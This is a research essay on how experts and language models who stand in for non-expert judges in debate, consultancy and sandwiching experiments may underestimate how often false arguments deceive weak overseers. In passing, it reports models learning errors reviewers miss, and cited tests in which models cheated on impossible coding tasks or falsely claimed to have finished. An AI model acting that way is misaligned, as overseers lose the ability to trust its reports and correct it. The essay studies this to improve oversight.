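# The curse of knowledge when experts stand in for weak overseers

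## Weak overseers and the experiments that imitate them

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how much of it less informed people will see. It can affect tests of human supervision in AI safety research. People who supervise a capable AI system may know less than the system does, so a supervision method has to hold up against false arguments that they would find convincing. Researchers can identify those arguments by showing them to non-experts and counting how many people believe them, but this takes time and money. Sometimes an expert who already knows the right answer, or a language model playing a non-expert, judges the arguments instead. Either stand-in may see through an argument that would have fooled real non-experts.

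A weak overseer is a person or model that must judge the work of a more knowledgeable or more capable system. Weak overseers are already common. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell just from reading the code whether it will run. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) places such cases at the far end of a scale of difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling a photograph. They can judge other tasks but not demonstrate them, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. In the hardest cases, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to detect, even with the whole answer in view. Researchers call the problem of supervising systems that give such answers scalable oversight.

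The problem gets worse when the overseer's opinion also serves as the training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and the main model learns to produce outputs that score well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this procedure trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in 2019, makes the same point with a human example. A physicist who is hired to answer physics questions, and paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson, has a reason to give lazy and incorrect answers as long as they look good.

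A system can learn to make errors that its reviewers miss without any intent to deceive them. If it makes many kinds of errors and reviewers catch most of them, training removes the ones they catch, because those cost the system reward, and leaves the ones that look right. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI agents that carry out safety research, and expect the agents' mistakes to cluster where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. They grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. But people do not always look in the right place. Studies reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) found that users take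 a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and that experienced developers assume code is correct once it passes its tests.

### Debate, consultancy and deception risk

One question that Barnes and colleagues used in their research is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because the floating cube displaces its own weight of water and then melts into that same amount of water. A physicist who wanted to defend a wrong answer could say that the level must fall because the bubble takes up room below the surface and its air escapes when the ice melts. This sounds quite reasonable to someone who has half forgotten Archimedes' principle.

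The correct answer, that the level stays the same, is called the ground truth. The experimenters know it and use it to score the judge. Overseers will want help most on questions where no independent source of truth exists, but on those questions an experimenter cannot tell whether the help worked. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) therefore recommend starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not.

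In consultancy, the layperson talks to one physicist, who argues for a single answer that may be false, and then decides whether to accept it. Michael and colleagues introduced the method as a baseline. Their consultant was randomly assigned to defend the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half, while the judge asked questions and chose when to stop. They meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one person faces a knowledgeable but unreliable party and cannot check its claims. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes a milder version called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The false arguments then come from real mistakes rather than an assignment to mislead.

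Debate adds a second physicist, who argues for a different answer, and the less informed judge picks between them. The hope is that, as Irving and colleagues claim, in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An honest physicist could ask what the trapped air weighs, which would weaken the bubble argument if the judge saw why the weight mattered. Irving and colleagues say that whether real judges do see such things is an empirical question.

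The quantity at stake is deception risk, the probability that a non-expert judge accepts a false conclusion under a given oversight method. It belongs to the method as well as to the argument, since the bubble argument may do well in consultancy and badly in debate. A closely related measure is persuasiveness, the share of non-expert judges who accept a conclusion after reading an argument for it. When the conclusion is false, its persuasiveness in a sample of judges is an estimate of the deception risk for readers of that argument. If 40 out of 100 laypeople hear about the bubble and decide that the level falls, the estimate is 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points of sampling error. With only ten laypeople the margin would be about 30 points, which is nearly useless. (Some of the 40 would have guessed wrong with no argument at all, so experimenters usually also record how judges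 do unaided.)

### Sandwiching

The standard design for these experiments comes from Cotra (2021), *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The experimenter picks a task at which a model is sandwiched between two groups of people, one less capable than the model and one more capable. The aim is to find a procedure that lets the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. Cotra's motivating case was health advice from GPT-3, a language model that had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness but tended to answer like a random internet user. Other suggestions were to have people who cannot code supervise a model that writes short functions, or to have people who speak only English or only French supervise a translation model with only a dictionary to help them. In the discussion under the post, Cotra endorsed a commenter's demand that the experts stay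 out of the training process entirely. This restriction makes sense because experts could not give the same help to a system more capable than they are.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed the proposal in detail and ran a simplified version. In the full design, the non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model until they are satisfied that they have succeeded. The experts come in only after that, to check whether the non-experts were right. In the simplified version, participants could only chat with the model, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, participants averaged 57% on their own and 75% with the assistant's help. The assistant alone scored 66% at best. Against a published estimate of 90% for experts,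 the help closed a little over half of the gap. But participants sometimes accepted confident, plausible, false claims from the assistant because they knew too little about the subject to object.

Full success would mean that non-experts using the method judge as well as experts do. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, this matters because experts using the same method might then reliably supervise systems that surpass experts. This extrapolation assumes that the gap between a layperson and a physicist resembles the gap between a physicist and a system that outclasses physicists, and no sandwiching experiment can check that assumption.

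The design depends on the non-experts lacking expertise, which is hard to ensure. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks and had to drop one from each group for performing too well. On MMLU, the person they dropped scored 84% without help, higher than the model. Michael and colleagues instead created the ignorance deliberately. Their debaters read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only the arguments and short quotations. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge didn't help, and in 91% of debates the judge began within five points of even odds. In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still recommend the basic design for research tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily and a non-expert cannot.

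### What the expert is for

Experts play several roles in these experiments. One is scoring, because someone in a sandwiching experiment has to judge which answers were right, and experts are qualified to do this by their knowledge of the subject.

Experts also serve as debaters. In human debates, people with access to the truth play the AI system, and Barnes and colleagues describe their debaters as "stand-ins for highly capable ML systems". Knowledge usually helps a debater, but not always. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science in which the lay judge mistook the lying expert for the honest one. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't realise what the judge was thinking, so never corrected a mistake that would have been easy to correct.

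That expert knew the subject but misjudged the listener. Judging the listener is the whole task for an informed expert, meaning someone who knows the correct answer and has to predict what a non-expert without it would conclude. The knowledge that makes an expert a good scorer may bias this prediction, because the expert cannot read the bubble argument as someone new to it would.

Experimenters can make this sort of prediction without calling it that. Irving and Askell require, among other things, that the experimenters know the true answer to a test question and that the false answers be plausible. The false answers have to be plausible to the judge, so unless the experimenters try each question on laypeople first, they are guessing how a layperson will react while already knowing the answer. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, and they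 also wanted dishonest answers to feel fundamentally disadvantaged to the experimenters and the participants. The first criterion measures judges' accuracy, while the second relies partly on the impressions of people who knew which side was lying.

### Three ways to get a verdict

A researcher who wants to know how a weak overseer would respond to an argument can ask real non-experts, ask an informed expert to predict their response, or use a model as the judge.

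Of these methods, only asking real non-experts directly observes how weak overseers judge, but it is slow. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, and collected their data from February to August 2023. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports 448 debate sessions with human judges, a large number for this field. Someone who has learned how a story ends is no longer ignorant of it, so Michael and colleagues allowed each participant to judge only one question per story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that when human verdicts feed into training, developers typically gather the labels in advance, which delays training and can leave the labels describing the behaviour of an earlier version of the model.

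An informed expert has none of these drawbacks. The expert can give an opinion on the bubble argument in a minute and then judge the next one, since there is no ignorance to lose. Often the expert is already available, having written the question or the argument.

Using models as judges is faster still. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that because human time is expensive, a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates. Kenton and colleagues used language models as "stand-ins for human judges" from the start to reduce cost and save time. Their experiments covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million model calls, too many for a human panel. Most of their judges were weaker models than the debaters, so at least part of the judges' ignorance was real.

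A capable model playing a non-expert is a different kind of stand-in. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask an AI system to design a website without knowing much about software. To run the experiment at scale, they had the model DeepSeek-R1 play the user. They assigned it a non-expert role and gave it the full specification of the website the user supposedly wanted, which they also used to score the results. Real users also have wishes, but seldom a finished specification. Zhou and colleagues checked the simulation against a set of real user interactions, whereas an expert's unrecorded guess is never checked this way.

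The savings are large enough that researchers will keep using experts as stand-ins for laypeople. The open question is whether knowing the answer biases an expert's prediction of what a layperson will believe, and if so, in which direction and by how much. An expert who sees the flaw in a false argument may assume that a layperson will see it too, and so underestimate the risk of deception. Experts could also overestimate the risk if they think laypeople are more gullible than they are. The size of the error matters as much as its direction. If the true deception rate is 40%, an expert who predicts 35% is no further off than a panel of a hundred laypeople might be, at a tiny fraction of the price, but an expert who predicts 10% makes a dangerous method look safe.

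## What the curse of knowledge is, how large it is and what causes it

The first direct evidence that informed people misjudge what uninformed people would conclude came from questions about history and psychotherapy. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war that the British began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes for each. Some students read only the account and judged how likely each outcome was. Others read the same account plus a sentence giving the outcome. Fischhoff gave different groups different outcomes, most of them false, so the results do not depend on the true outcome having been the most likely.

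Students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those told that the British had won said the account made this 57% likely. For a Gurkha victory, the estimates were 21% among students not told the ending and 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. In 24 such comparisons across four events, hearing an outcome raised its judged probability every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

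It also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for students who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 for students who had heard no outcome.

So far this need not be a mistake. The result of a war is evidence about how such wars go, and a student who learns of a Gurkha victory may have good reason to take mountain warfare more seriously. Fischhoff therefore also asked questions that the outcome should not have affected. In a second experiment, students who had heard an outcome had to answer as if they had not. Their answers were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not heard it. In a third, they had to predict the answers of other students who did not know the outcome,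 which is the task of an informed expert. Their predictions were 8.7 points higher than those of students who made the same prediction without knowing the outcome. The predictions of these uninformed students came within 3.5 points, on average, of what uninformed students had actually said.

When the less informed person is one's own earlier self, psychologists call the effect hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. When the students tried to recall their predictions weeks or months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they thought had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they thought had not. According to the review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), more than 800 scholarly papers have dealt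 with the effect, in areas including labour disputes and medical diagnosis. Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011) tested 194 people aged 3 to 95 and found the bias in every age group.

### The bias weight

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber introduced the term "curse of knowledge", which Robin Hogarth had suggested, to economics in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). Economists usually assume that a better-informed person, such as the seller of a used car, can work out exactly what a less informed buyer will think. Camerer and colleagues expressed this assumption as an equation and measured how far people depart from it.

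Let X be some unknown quantity, such as a company's earnings next year. Let I₀ be what the less informed person knows, and I₁ what the better-informed person knows, which is everything in I₀ plus something more. E(X|I₀) is the best forecast of X that anyone could make from I₀ alone. The better-informed person has to forecast this forecast, and a mathematical rule called the law of iterated expectations gives the right answer:

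E[E(X|I₀)|I₁] = E(X|I₀)

In words, the best prediction of the less informed person's forecast is that forecast itself, whatever else the predictor knows. The predictor has all of I₀ and can therefore repeat the other person's reasoning. The extra information is about X and doesn't change what follows from I₀.

Under the curse of knowledge the prediction ends up somewhere between the uninformed forecast and the informed one. Camerer and colleagues described this with a weighted average:

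E[E(X|I₀)|I₁] = ωE(X|I₁) + (1 − ω)E(X|I₀)

The bias weight ω is 0 for someone who follows the law and 1 for someone who assumes that everybody else has the same information. A bit of rearranging turns the model into a bias index, which recovers ω from three measurable numbers:

ω = (prediction − uninformed forecast) / (informed forecast − uninformed forecast)

Suppose readers of a report forecast earnings of $3.00 a share and the company then earned $4.00. Someone who has seen the true figure guesses that the readers forecast $3.40. The guess is $0.40 above the readers' forecast, and the truth is $1.00 above it, so ω is 0.4. If the company had earned $2.00, the guess would have been $2.60 with the same ω. Predictions shift towards what the predictor knows, so they can be too high or too low.

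The law assumes that the predictor knows exactly what information the other person has, which is seldom true outside the laboratory. A physicist who doesn't know how much physics a layperson remembers may sensibly give some weight to the correct answer, because laypeople are right more often than chance on many questions. A positive ω then partly reflects a reasonable guess about how much other people know. To call it a bias, an experimenter has to show that people without the extra knowledge would have predicted better.

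### Eight companies and two markets

Camerer and colleagues collected the uninformed forecasts first. They gave 51 students at the Wharton business school reports from Value Line, an investment research service, on eight real but little-known companies. Each report listed the company's earnings from 1970 to 1979 and described its prospects for 1980. The students forecast each company's 1980 earnings and earned a dollar for each forecast within 10% of the actual figure.

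The informed participants saw the same reports with the true 1980 earnings filled in. They had to predict the Wharton students' average forecast. Among them were 32 business students in Chicago who worked alone and earned a dollar for each answer within 10% of that average. Their predictions lay between the uninformed forecast and the truth, as the model predicts when ω is strictly between 0 and 1.

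Another 31 Chicago students made the same prediction without seeing the 1980 earnings. Their answers scattered around the Wharton average and did not lean either way. Students with only the report could therefore predict their peers' forecasts without bias, which the law of iterated expectations cannot establish. The informed students would have been less biased if they had not seen those earnings.

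One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, illustrates how the error might arise. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would probably reduce earnings less in 1980. The 30 cents stand out from the rest of the report mainly because they explain the rise in earnings, which a reader who hasn't seen the 1980 figure doesn't know about. Someone who has seen it may still think that any careful reader would add the 30 cents back and predict about $3.67. Similarly, to a physicist considering the melting ice cube, the weight of the trapped air may seem the obvious thing to ask about only because the physicist knows that it settles the question.

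Thirteen of the 32 informed Chicago students were told the true Wharton average after each prediction, but they showed no less bias overall than the 19 who got no feedback. The groups were small, however, and the direction of the difference between them varied by company, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Camerer and colleagues also paid every participant for accuracy. The bias persisted, but without an unpaid group they could not show whether payment reduced it.

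Trading reduced the bias. Two groups of nine Wharton students, who also knew the 1980 earnings, traded assets that paid a dividend equal to the first group's average forecast. A trader who let the true earnings influence a price would lose money to one who did not. Prices still settled between the uninformed forecast and the truth, but the traders' own estimates after trading showed about half as much bias as those of the students who worked alone. The improvement was statistically significant for three of the eight companies, but for two others the traders were slightly more biased.

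Camerer and colleagues suspected that the least biased traders had led the others. They ranked the traders by the bias in their first estimates and found that the less biased ones made slightly more than their share of bids, offers and trades. The traders also had some idea of how they compared. They were asked afterwards to rank themselves on how well they had predicted the first group's forecasts, and their rankings correlated at 0.58 and 0.78 with the true ones. These correlations probably overstate how well the traders knew their standing, because they had already seen the results.

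### Puzzles and hidden differences

Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, used a task that is closer than earnings forecasting to a layperson noticing a flaw, because people have to spot something. They showed 66 business students short clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures. In one pair, a helicopter's shadow appeared in only one of the pictures. Most people find such differences hard to see until someone points them out, and then hard to overlook.

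Only 20% of the students found the difference unaided. When students had not been told the difference, they predicted that 30% of their uninformed classmates would find it. When the experimenters told them in advance, they predicted 58%. Each student made both kinds of prediction, on different clips, so the gap does not come from comparing different people.

Not all of an informed person's error is due to the curse. The uninformed students already overestimated their classmates by 10 points, and knowing the answer added another 28. If full bias means assuming that everyone will see the difference, the bias index is (58 − 20)/(100 − 20), or about 0.48, when measured from the true figure, and (58 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 0.40, when measured from the uninformed students' prediction. The second figure is the better estimate of the effect of knowing the answer.

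People made similar predictions whether they had been given the answer or had found it themselves. Thirteen students spotted the difference on their own before making a prediction, and they expected 63% of their classmates to do the same. The students who failed to spot it predicted 22%, which was almost exactly right. The group of thirteen was small, and perhaps people who are good at such tasks assume that others are too. Still, the result gives no reason to think that working out an answer reminds people how hard it was to find.

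In another experiment, Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to predict how long someone would need to solve a puzzle that depended on a single insight. The solvers took 422 seconds on average, with failed attempts counted as the full ten minutes. Predictors who did not know the solution guessed 281 seconds, and those who knew it guessed 216. Predictors earned a cent for each second of their guess, but nothing if the solver finished sooner, so the guesses may not be their best estimates of the average time. Both groups were paid this way, so the payment rule is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

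Many people did not expect that knowing the answer would make predictions worse. In the puzzle experiment, a third set of participants could choose whether an informed or an uninformed predictor would determine their earnings. An informed one was chosen by 33 of 53, though a majority of this size could be chance. In the picture experiment, 29% of the students gave up a 50-cent bonus to learn the difference before predicting. On average, they predicted that 55% of people would spot it, and none of them earned anything. In a later experiment, people repeatedly chose whose predictions would determine their pay. The share who paid extra for an informed predictor fell from 34% to 19% over the last three of six rounds, once they could see how many people had actually spotted the difference. They had learned whom to rely on, but the experiment did not test whether they would also learn to set aside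 an answer they knew themselves.

Loewenstein and colleagues warn against applying these results to every kind of problem. An earlier study by Hoch and Loewenstein found that knowing the answer to a trivia question often improves predictions about who else will know it, because a surprising answer suggests that few people will. Seeing the solution to an insight problem makes these predictions worse, because the solution then looks obvious. The flaw in a false argument seems more like the missing shadow than like a trivia answer. If so, the larger numbers are the relevant ones, but this is an analogy, and the experiments did not involve arguments.

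### What counts as full bias

These studies don't give a single value of ω that carries over to an expert who predicts a layperson's verdict, and Fischhoff's results show why. Each of his events had four possible outcomes, so the average outcome started with a probability of 25%. Informed students expected uninformed ones to give it about 8.7 points more. If full bias means assuming that the others were certain of the outcome, the students' bias was 8.7 of a possible 75 points, and ω is only about 0.12.

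But Fischhoff's informed students were not certain of the outcome themselves, and very few of them thought that the account made it inevitable. Knowing the ending had raised their own estimate of its probability by 10.8 points, and they included most of that rise when they estimated how people who did not know the ending would judge it, so ω is roughly 0.8 when measured against their own judgments. Both calculations are correct, but the earlier one measures how far people assume that others know the truth, while this one measures how far they assume that others read the evidence as they do.

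The second question is often closer to what an expert has to judge, because an expert looking at a false argument is unlikely to think the layperson already knows the answer.

Studies using false-belief tasks suggest that the bias can be quite small. In these tasks, participants predict where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while the character was away. Birch and Bloom reported in 2007 that adults who knew the object's new location thought the character was more likely to look there than adults who didn't know it, at least when the location was a plausible place to look. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt repeated the experiment in 2014 with larger samples and found a considerably smaller effect. The effect may be small because the story makes the character's ignorance obvious. A person reading an argument has no comparable reminder of which parts a layperson would fail to question.

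Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people try to answer as if they had not heard the outcome. It found a moderately large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, both also looked at symptoms of depression. The entry doesn't give their sample sizes, so they may have been too small to detect a significant difference. They are a reason to distrust the exact size of Fischhoff's effects, but a weaker reason to doubt that the bias exists, since the experiments with earnings, puzzles and pictures found it using other methods.

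### Real expertise

In all of these experiments the "informed" person was an ordinary student who had learned one fact a few minutes earlier. The gap between an expert and a novice is much larger than that. Years of practice might make the bias worse, because the expert has forgotten what it was like not to know, or reduce it, because many experts have spent a lot of time watching beginners make mistakes.

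The best-known test is an experiment that Pamela Hinds published in 1999, when many people had never owned a mobile phone. People with different amounts of experience predicted how long beginners would take to complete tasks on one, such as saving and deleting a voicemail message. Loewenstein and colleagues report that experts predicted less accurately than people with an intermediate amount of experience. The experts underestimated how long beginners would need. According to OpenSesame, a company that sells online courses, the underestimate grew with the predictor's expertise.

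Hinds also tried to correct the experts' predictions in two ways, by having them recall how they had learned the skill and by giving them a list of problems that beginners commonly run into. According to OpenSesame, neither method made the predictions more accurate. According to the same account, the experts listed as many steps in the task as the beginners did, which may help explain why the methods failed. The experts seem to have known what a beginner would have to do but misjudged how hard each step would be.

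This is stronger evidence about informed experts than any experiment with a leaked answer, because the predictors had real knowledge, acquired in the normal way. It also suggests that a stand-in who knows somewhat more than the weak overseer may be better than one who knows much more. But the predictors were estimating how long beginners would need for a practical skill. Someone could greatly underestimate how long people take to learn to use voicemail and still have a fair idea of which false claims about it they would believe.

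There is some evidence of the bias in other professions. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, cite several studies in which teachers overestimated what their students knew, across different subjects and age groups, even though teachers get a lot of practice at judging this and see regular test results that could correct them. Camerer and colleagues mention a study of doctors who found diagnoses easier in retrospect after hearing cases discussed. Neither finding separates the effect of knowledge from other causes, such as a teacher's hope that the lessons worked, but both are evidence against the idea that experience with less informed people is enough to remove the bias.

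### Calibration and resolution

Predictions about other people can get the overall level wrong or the ranking wrong, and these errors have different consequences. Suppose that three false arguments would fool 60%, 40% and 20% of laypeople. An expert who predicts 30%, 20% and 10% ranks the arguments correctly but underestimates each rate by half. Another expert who predicts 40% for all three is right on average but hasn't identified which argument fools the most people.

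The first expert lacks calibration, which means their predictions are too high or too low on average. The other lacks resolution, the ability to put items in the right order. An expert with good resolution but poor calibration could still choose the most misleading arguments from a set for real non-experts to read, but could not say whether a method of oversight is safe. The earlier experiments dealt almost entirely with calibration.

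Tullis and Feder measured both. They had 100 students answer 40 trivia questions to find out how hard each question was for people who had not studied it. The share of correct answers ranged from 2% on the hardest question to 89% on the easiest. In their first experiment, 131 other students answered each question, saw the correct answer, and estimated what percentage of students would know it without having studied it. These students then went through all the questions twice more, and the share they answered correctly rose from 43% in the first round to 88% in the third.

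As they learned, their estimates became slightly worse in both respects. They overestimated other students by 9 percentage points in the first round and by 12 in the third. Resolution, measured as the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty of the questions, fell from 0.55 to 0.49. Both changes are statistically reliable but not large. The increase of 3 percentage points in overestimation is much smaller than the 28 points that Loewenstein and colleagues found with the pictures. However, the students had already seen each answer once before their first estimate, and that may have caused most of the error.

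The second experiment supports this. The students saw the correct answers to only half of the questions. On the other half, their estimates of other students' performance were accurate on average to within about a percentage point in every round. On the questions whose answers they saw, they overestimated other students' performance by about 6 points after one viewing and nearly 10 after three, according to the linear model that Tullis and Feder fitted to the results.

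The results for resolution were different, and less bad for experts than the name of the bias suggests. Students ranked the questions by difficulty more accurately when they had seen the answers (a correlation of about 0.55 in the first round) than when they had not (about 0.44). This agrees with the earlier trivia finding that an obscure answer is a clue that the question is hard. Resolution then declined over the rounds by about the same amount whether or not students had seen the answers. Learning cannot explain the decline for the questions whose answers they never saw, because they learned nothing about those questions. Going over the same material repeatedly may be enough to make people worse at judging what is hard. The same could happen to an expert who writes and revises a false argument many times before estimating how convincing it is.

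Tullis and Feder also ran a version in which students did not have to answer each question before estimating. In that version, neither calibration nor resolution got worse from round to round, but students still gave estimates about 6 points higher when the answer was on the screen than when it was not.

### Why it happens

The most familiar explanation is that people fail to suppress what they know. They start from their own view of a question, because it comes to mind automatically, and then adjust it to allow for the other person's ignorance. The adjustment takes effort, and people stop too soon. Fischhoff's experiments fit this explanation quite well, because students who tried to ignore an outcome were only a little less affected by it than students who did not try. The age pattern that Bernstein and colleagues found also fits. Bias was greatest in preschool children and older adults,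 who tend to have more trouble suppressing a response. However, they traced the preschoolers' extra bias to a more basic mistake. When the children tried to recall their original answer, they gave the correct one instead.

Birch and colleagues proposed a different cause in 2017. When an answer comes to mind quickly, people infer that it is easy and that others will know it too. On this view, the informed person may be trying to take the other person's perspective but misreads a feeling of familiarity. If so, familiarity alone should produce the bias, even in someone who doesn't know the answer.

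Tullis and Feder favour a third account, in which people lose useful information when they learn. Someone who struggles with a question has a good clue that others will struggle too. After learning the answer, the same person no longer has that clue and must guess what makes a question hard. An expert in this position may know that laypeople see things differently but be unable to say how.

To choose between these accounts, Tullis and Feder measured how well a student's own success and speed on the questions matched the questions' difficulty for others, and how closely the student's estimates followed that success and speed. If people fail to suppress their own experience, they should keep relying on it after it stops being informative, and the gap between the two measures should widen. In the first experiment, the gap closed instead. In the linear model, the weight that students should have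 given their own experience fell from about 0.48 to 0.29 over the three rounds, while the weight they did give it fell from about 0.57 to 0.30. The students noticed that their experience had become a poor guide and relied on it less, but they had nothing better to use, and their estimates became noisier.

A final experiment, with 352 students, tested a way to reduce this reliance. The students studied some answers up to three times and others not at all. Half then answered each question just before estimating how many others would know it, while the rest gave all their estimates before answering any questions. The students who estimated first relied less on their own experience, with a weight of 0.48 against 0.55, but their resolution was no better, at 0.47 against 0.48. Having studied the answers harmed their calibration slightly less, but still a great deal.

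Tullis and Feder conclude that lack of information makes the estimates inaccurate more than reliance on one's own knowledge does. The last experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest. The students' own experience should have had a weight of only about 0.35 in both groups, so even the group that relied on it less still relied on it too much. The change in procedure removed only a little over a third of this excess reliance, so the result does not rule out that a stronger intervention would have improved resolution.

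The evidence against the familiarity account is also indirect. The students answered faster as the rounds went on but put less weight on their own performance, which would be surprising if they were mistaking speed for ease. On the questions whose answers they never saw, their response times fell from about 11 seconds to under 5, while their estimates of other people hardly changed. Familiarity with a question therefore did not make them think that others knew the answer, though familiarity with an answer or an argument still might.

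All of this concerns resolution. On calibration, Tullis and Feder say that their data cannot separate the competing explanations, and an error that makes a dangerous method look safe would show up in calibration. The explanations suggest different remedies. If experts fail to suppress what they know, a procedure that makes them try harder or look away from the answer might reduce the bias. If they lack information about laypeople, they need that information, because effort cannot replace it.

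Fischhoff's preferred explanation is less hopeful than either. He thought people immediately combine an outcome with everything else they know about an event, which changes what the other facts mean to them. The students who believed the British had won saw the officers' hard-won caution as an important fact, and expected uninformed students to have seen its importance too. Someone whose view has changed in this way can't go back to the earlier one, and may not notice the change. If he was right, the physicist in the ice cube example now sees the bubble argument as flawed, and no longer as a plausible account of where the air goes.

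## How knowing the answer lowers estimates of deception risk

A physicist who can no longer find the bubble argument plausible may still have to estimate how many laypeople would believe it. The bias weight ω gives a rough idea of how wrong that estimate could be. Camerer and colleagues applied it to company earnings, but their model also covers events that either happen or don't, so it extends fairly naturally to a judge who accepts or rejects a conclusion. Their participants did not read arguments, however, so the calculations here illustrate what the bias would do if it worked the same way for arguments. Most of the numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic.

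### False and true arguments

Let p be the share of non-expert judges who accept a false conclusion after reading an argument for it. This takes the place of the uninformed forecast. An expert who knows that the conclusion is false would never accept it, so the informed forecast is 0. The expert's prediction is the weighted average of the two:

predicted p = ω × 0 + (1 − ω)p = (1 − ω)p

The prediction is too low by ωp, so for a given ω, the underestimate is largest for the arguments that fool the most people. If the bubble argument fools 40% of laypeople, a physicist with an ω of 0.5 predicts 20%, and one with an ω of 0.75 predicts 10%.

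For a true conclusion the error goes the other way. Let q be the share of judges who accept it. The expert would always accept it, so the informed forecast is 1:

predicted q = ω × 1 + (1 − ω)q = q + ω(1 − q)

Suppose 60% of laypeople accept a false argument and 70% accept a true one. With an ω of 0.5, the expert predicts 30% and 85%. The expert therefore expects a difference of 55 percentage points, but the real difference is 10. Anyone relying on these predictions would conclude that laypeople are good at telling the two arguments apart, when in fact most laypeople accept each of them.

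Subtracting one formula from the other gives the predicted gap:

predicted q − predicted p = (1 − ω)(q − p) + ω

If laypeople find both arguments equally convincing, the expert still predicts that the true one will do better by ω. The bias can also hide cases where the false argument does better. If 60% accept the false argument and only 40% the true one, an expert with an ω of 0.2 predicts 48% and 52%. Once ω reaches 0.5, the expert never predicts more than 50% for a false argument or less than 50% for a true one. The case for debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and an expert this biased would expect the truth to do at least as well as the lie however laypeople behaved.

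### Judge accuracy

The same reasoning applies to a, the share of verdicts that are correct. The expert would always choose the right answer, so the prediction is a + ω(1 − a), and the expert expects only a fraction 1 − ω of the errors that judges really make. If ω is 0.5, a method whose judges are right 80% of the time appears to meet a 90% standard, and judges who flip a coin appear to score 75%.

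This formula follows from the other two. If a consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, the judge is right either by accepting a true conclusion or by rejecting a false one, so a = (q + 1 − p)/2. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges who talked to GPT-4 as a consultant were right 74% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, which averages out at about 80%. An expert with an ω of 0.5 would have predicted 87% and just under 94%, or about 90% overall, which is roughly the standard that Barnes and colleagues set for debate. (They measured their judges' accuracy instead of predicting it, so the bias could not inflate their own results.)

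The coin-flip case also occurs in practice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 51% of the time before consultancy and 49% afterwards, while other judges improved from 41% to 58% with debate. An expert with an ω of 0.5 would have predicted final scores of about 74% for consultancy and 79% for debate. The expert would have ranked the two methods correctly but predicted a difference of less than 5 points, when the real difference was 9. The bias therefore exaggerates how well judges separate truth from falsehood, and it also makes an ineffective method look closer to an effective one.

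How much this matters depends on ω. The table shows the same examples with ω = 0.40, from the picture experiment, and ω = 0.12, the lower of the two values from Fischhoff's experiment.

| Bias weight ω | Prediction for a false argument that 60% accept | Prediction for a true argument that 70% accept | Predicted gap | Prediction for judges who are right 80% of the time | Prediction for judges who are right 50% of the time |
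|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 80% | 50% |
| 0.12 | 53% | 74% | 21 points | 82% | 56% |
| 0.40 | 36% | 82% | 46 points | 88% | 70% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 85% | 55 points | 90% | 75% |

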